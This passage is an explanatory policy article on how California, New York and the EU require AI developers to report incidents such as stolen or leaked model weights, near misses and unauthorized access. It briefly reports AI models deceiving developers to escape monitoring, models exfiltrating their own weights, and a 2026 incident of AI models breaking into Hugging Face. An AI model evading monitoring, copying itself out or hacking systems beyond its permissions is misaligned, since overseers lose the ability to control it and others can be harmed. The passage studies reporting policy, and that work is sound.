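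Harm from a catastrophe also counts, but only if the catastrophe causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose criminals steal the weights of Larkfield's hacking model and use them to take $900 million from banks. If nobody is hurt, Larkfield probably has nothing to report under SB 53.

The law does cover one kind of near miss. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, even if no harm results, when the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The law does not require a similar early warning when someone steals a model's weights.

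The injury condition mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. California concluded that the incident fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto his broader bill two years earlier. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

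A leak can break SB 53 without being reportable. If Larkfield's framework promises two-person approval and an employee copies the weights alone, Larkfield has failed to follow its own framework, but the state may never find out. Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. This could help reveal leaks, since outsiders noticed most of the known ones first.

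### New York dropped a broader definition

An earlier New York State Senate draft of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered the theft or "inadvertent release" of model weights, unauthorized access to them, and any unauthorized use of a large model. Even if nobody was injured, an event counted if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

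The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 kept the increased-risk test, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendment removed the broader definition before it took effect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the amendment replaced much of the text with language similar to California's.

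The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses California's definition, including the injury condition for weights. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will then have 72 hours to report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services after they determine that an incident has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The new office may consider additional reporting requirements, which could let New York cover more leaks without another act.

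Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Europe covers stolen weights

The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", to the European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. Exfiltration means that an unauthorized person, or the model itself, accesses the weights or moves them out of secure storage. Under the code's wording, such a breach must be reported even if no one is injured. The deadline is shorter than the ten days allowed for reporting a death, presumably because a quick response can still limit the damage from stolen weights.

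The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as death, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure, and this definition prevails if the code conflicts with it. A developer could therefore argue that a theft of weights is not a serious incident until someone uses the stolen weights to do harm. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a commentary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open.

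The code is voluntary, but developers who don't follow it must still comply with the AI Act and may show that they do in another way. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The code is less clear about whether signatories must report accidental releases. It includes "accidental model leakage" among the insider threats they must guard against, but its reporting rule doesn't mention such leaks. If a Larkfield engineer uploads the weights to a public site by mistake, no unauthorized person has taken them out of secure storage, so the definition of exfiltration doesn't clearly cover the event. Larkfield might still have to report it as a serious breach.

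The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Signatories don't have to report each one. But if a near miss seriously weakens their case that a model's risks are acceptable, they must update the model's safety report and send the new version to the AI Office. The developer decides whether a near miss meets that threshold.

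The European reports would also be more useful for learning than California's. California asks for the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Signatories of the EU code must eventually provide the chain of events, the harm, their response and a root cause analysis, which is most of what a good public investigation would contain. The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

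### The five episodes under each definition

The table treats the episodes as if the rules had applied to every developer and model at the time, but LLaMA was far too small to meet the rules' computing thresholds. Training a language model takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, or word fragment, of training text. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.5 × 10²³ calculations. The American laws start at 10²⁶ calculations, about 180 times as many, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵.

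| Episode | California now, New York from 2027 | New York's earlier draft | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA weights | No, because nobody was injured | Covered in kind, but evidence of increased risk was weak | Arguable, since the copy probably came from a recipient, not from Meta's storage |
| Miqu weights | No, because nobody was injured | Covered in kind, but evidence of increased risk was weak | Arguable, for the same reason |
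| Sora access | No, because no weights escaped | Unauthorized use counts, but the risk was small | Probably not |
| Mythos drafts and Claude Code source | No, because no weights escaped | Probably not | Probably not |
| Mythos Preview access | No, because no weights escaped and nobody was injured | Probably yes | Unclear, but possibly a near miss that requires an updated safety report |

The American definitions don't include source code. The EU's definition of exfiltration covers a model's "associated assets", which might include some code but probably not the harness of a programming tool. Anthropic also shipped the Claude Code source in its own package, so nobody took it from secure storage.

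A court would probably not count unauthorized use of a hosted model as access to its weights, because someone who sends requests to the model uses the weights without seeing them. New York's draft avoided this problem by listing unauthorized use separately. The separate listing would have mattered most for Mythos Preview, because a few weeks' use of a strong hacking model could be more dangerous than a permanent copy of a weak one.

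### Whether developers should report near misses

If Larkfield's hacking model leaked, under SB 53 the company could wait to report it until someone was hurt. By then, the report would be too late to prevent that injury. If the government knew about the leak at once, it could warn hospitals and power companies to install security updates and watch for attacks.

Leaks are also rare at any one company, so each company learns slowly from its own leaks. Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of a packaging leak in a given year. Larkfield, one of the five, would wait five years on average for its first. But the chance of at least one leak among the five within a year is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If they all reported to a body that passed on the lessons, Larkfield would probably get a warning in the first year.

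One objection to a reporting duty is the work it would create. Suppose a law covered every blocked upload and misplaced token, and Larkfield had 500 of these a year. At ten hours per report, the paperwork would occupy almost three full-time employees. If ten companies did the same, officials would receive 5,000 reports a year and might overlook the one about a stolen model. This is a good argument against a very broad duty but a weak one against a duty to report lost weights. Even if the law also covered unauthorized use of models that a developer restricts for safety reasons, only three of the five main episodes (LLaMA, Miqu and Mythos Preview) would have required a report in just over three years.

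Reports can also expose weaknesses, because an agency that collects descriptions of unfixed flaws at every leading developer becomes an attractive target for spies. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, but those exemptions don't protect the reports from hackers. A safer rule would require developers to report a leak promptly but let them withhold technical details until they had fixed the flaw.

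Defensive reporting is a harder problem. Lawyers may write reports that satisfy the law but don't help anyone learn from the incident. Worse, if a deadline starts when a developer learns of an incident, developers have a reason not to look very hard for incidents. Larkfield might stop searching its old records if every discovery created a legal duty and a risk of fines.

Aviation separates reporting from enforcement by having NASA collect the reports while the FAA handles penalties. The American AI laws keep reports from the public but let enforcers see them. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass them to other state agencies, and New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. Sharing reports with enforcers is reasonable after a disaster, but it will make a company hesitate to volunteer an embarrassing near miss.

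A combination of mandatory and voluntary reporting would probably work better than either alone. Developers would have to report any loss of a large model's weights, and any unauthorized use of a model they had restricted as dangerous, whether or not anyone was hurt. They could voluntarily report packaging errors, exposed drafts and blocked uploads to a separate body that could not punish them. A developer that concealed a loss of weights would still face penalties, since confidentiality is supposed to encourage reporting.

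California may expand its incident reporting rules. Experts and state officials recommended this in November 2026, along with mandatory outside oversight and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement doesn't specify whether leaks without injury would count. New California laws usually take effect the following January, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028. Legislators can make a law take effect sooner with a two-thirds vote. However, the US Justice Department has a task force that challenges state AI laws, including California's.
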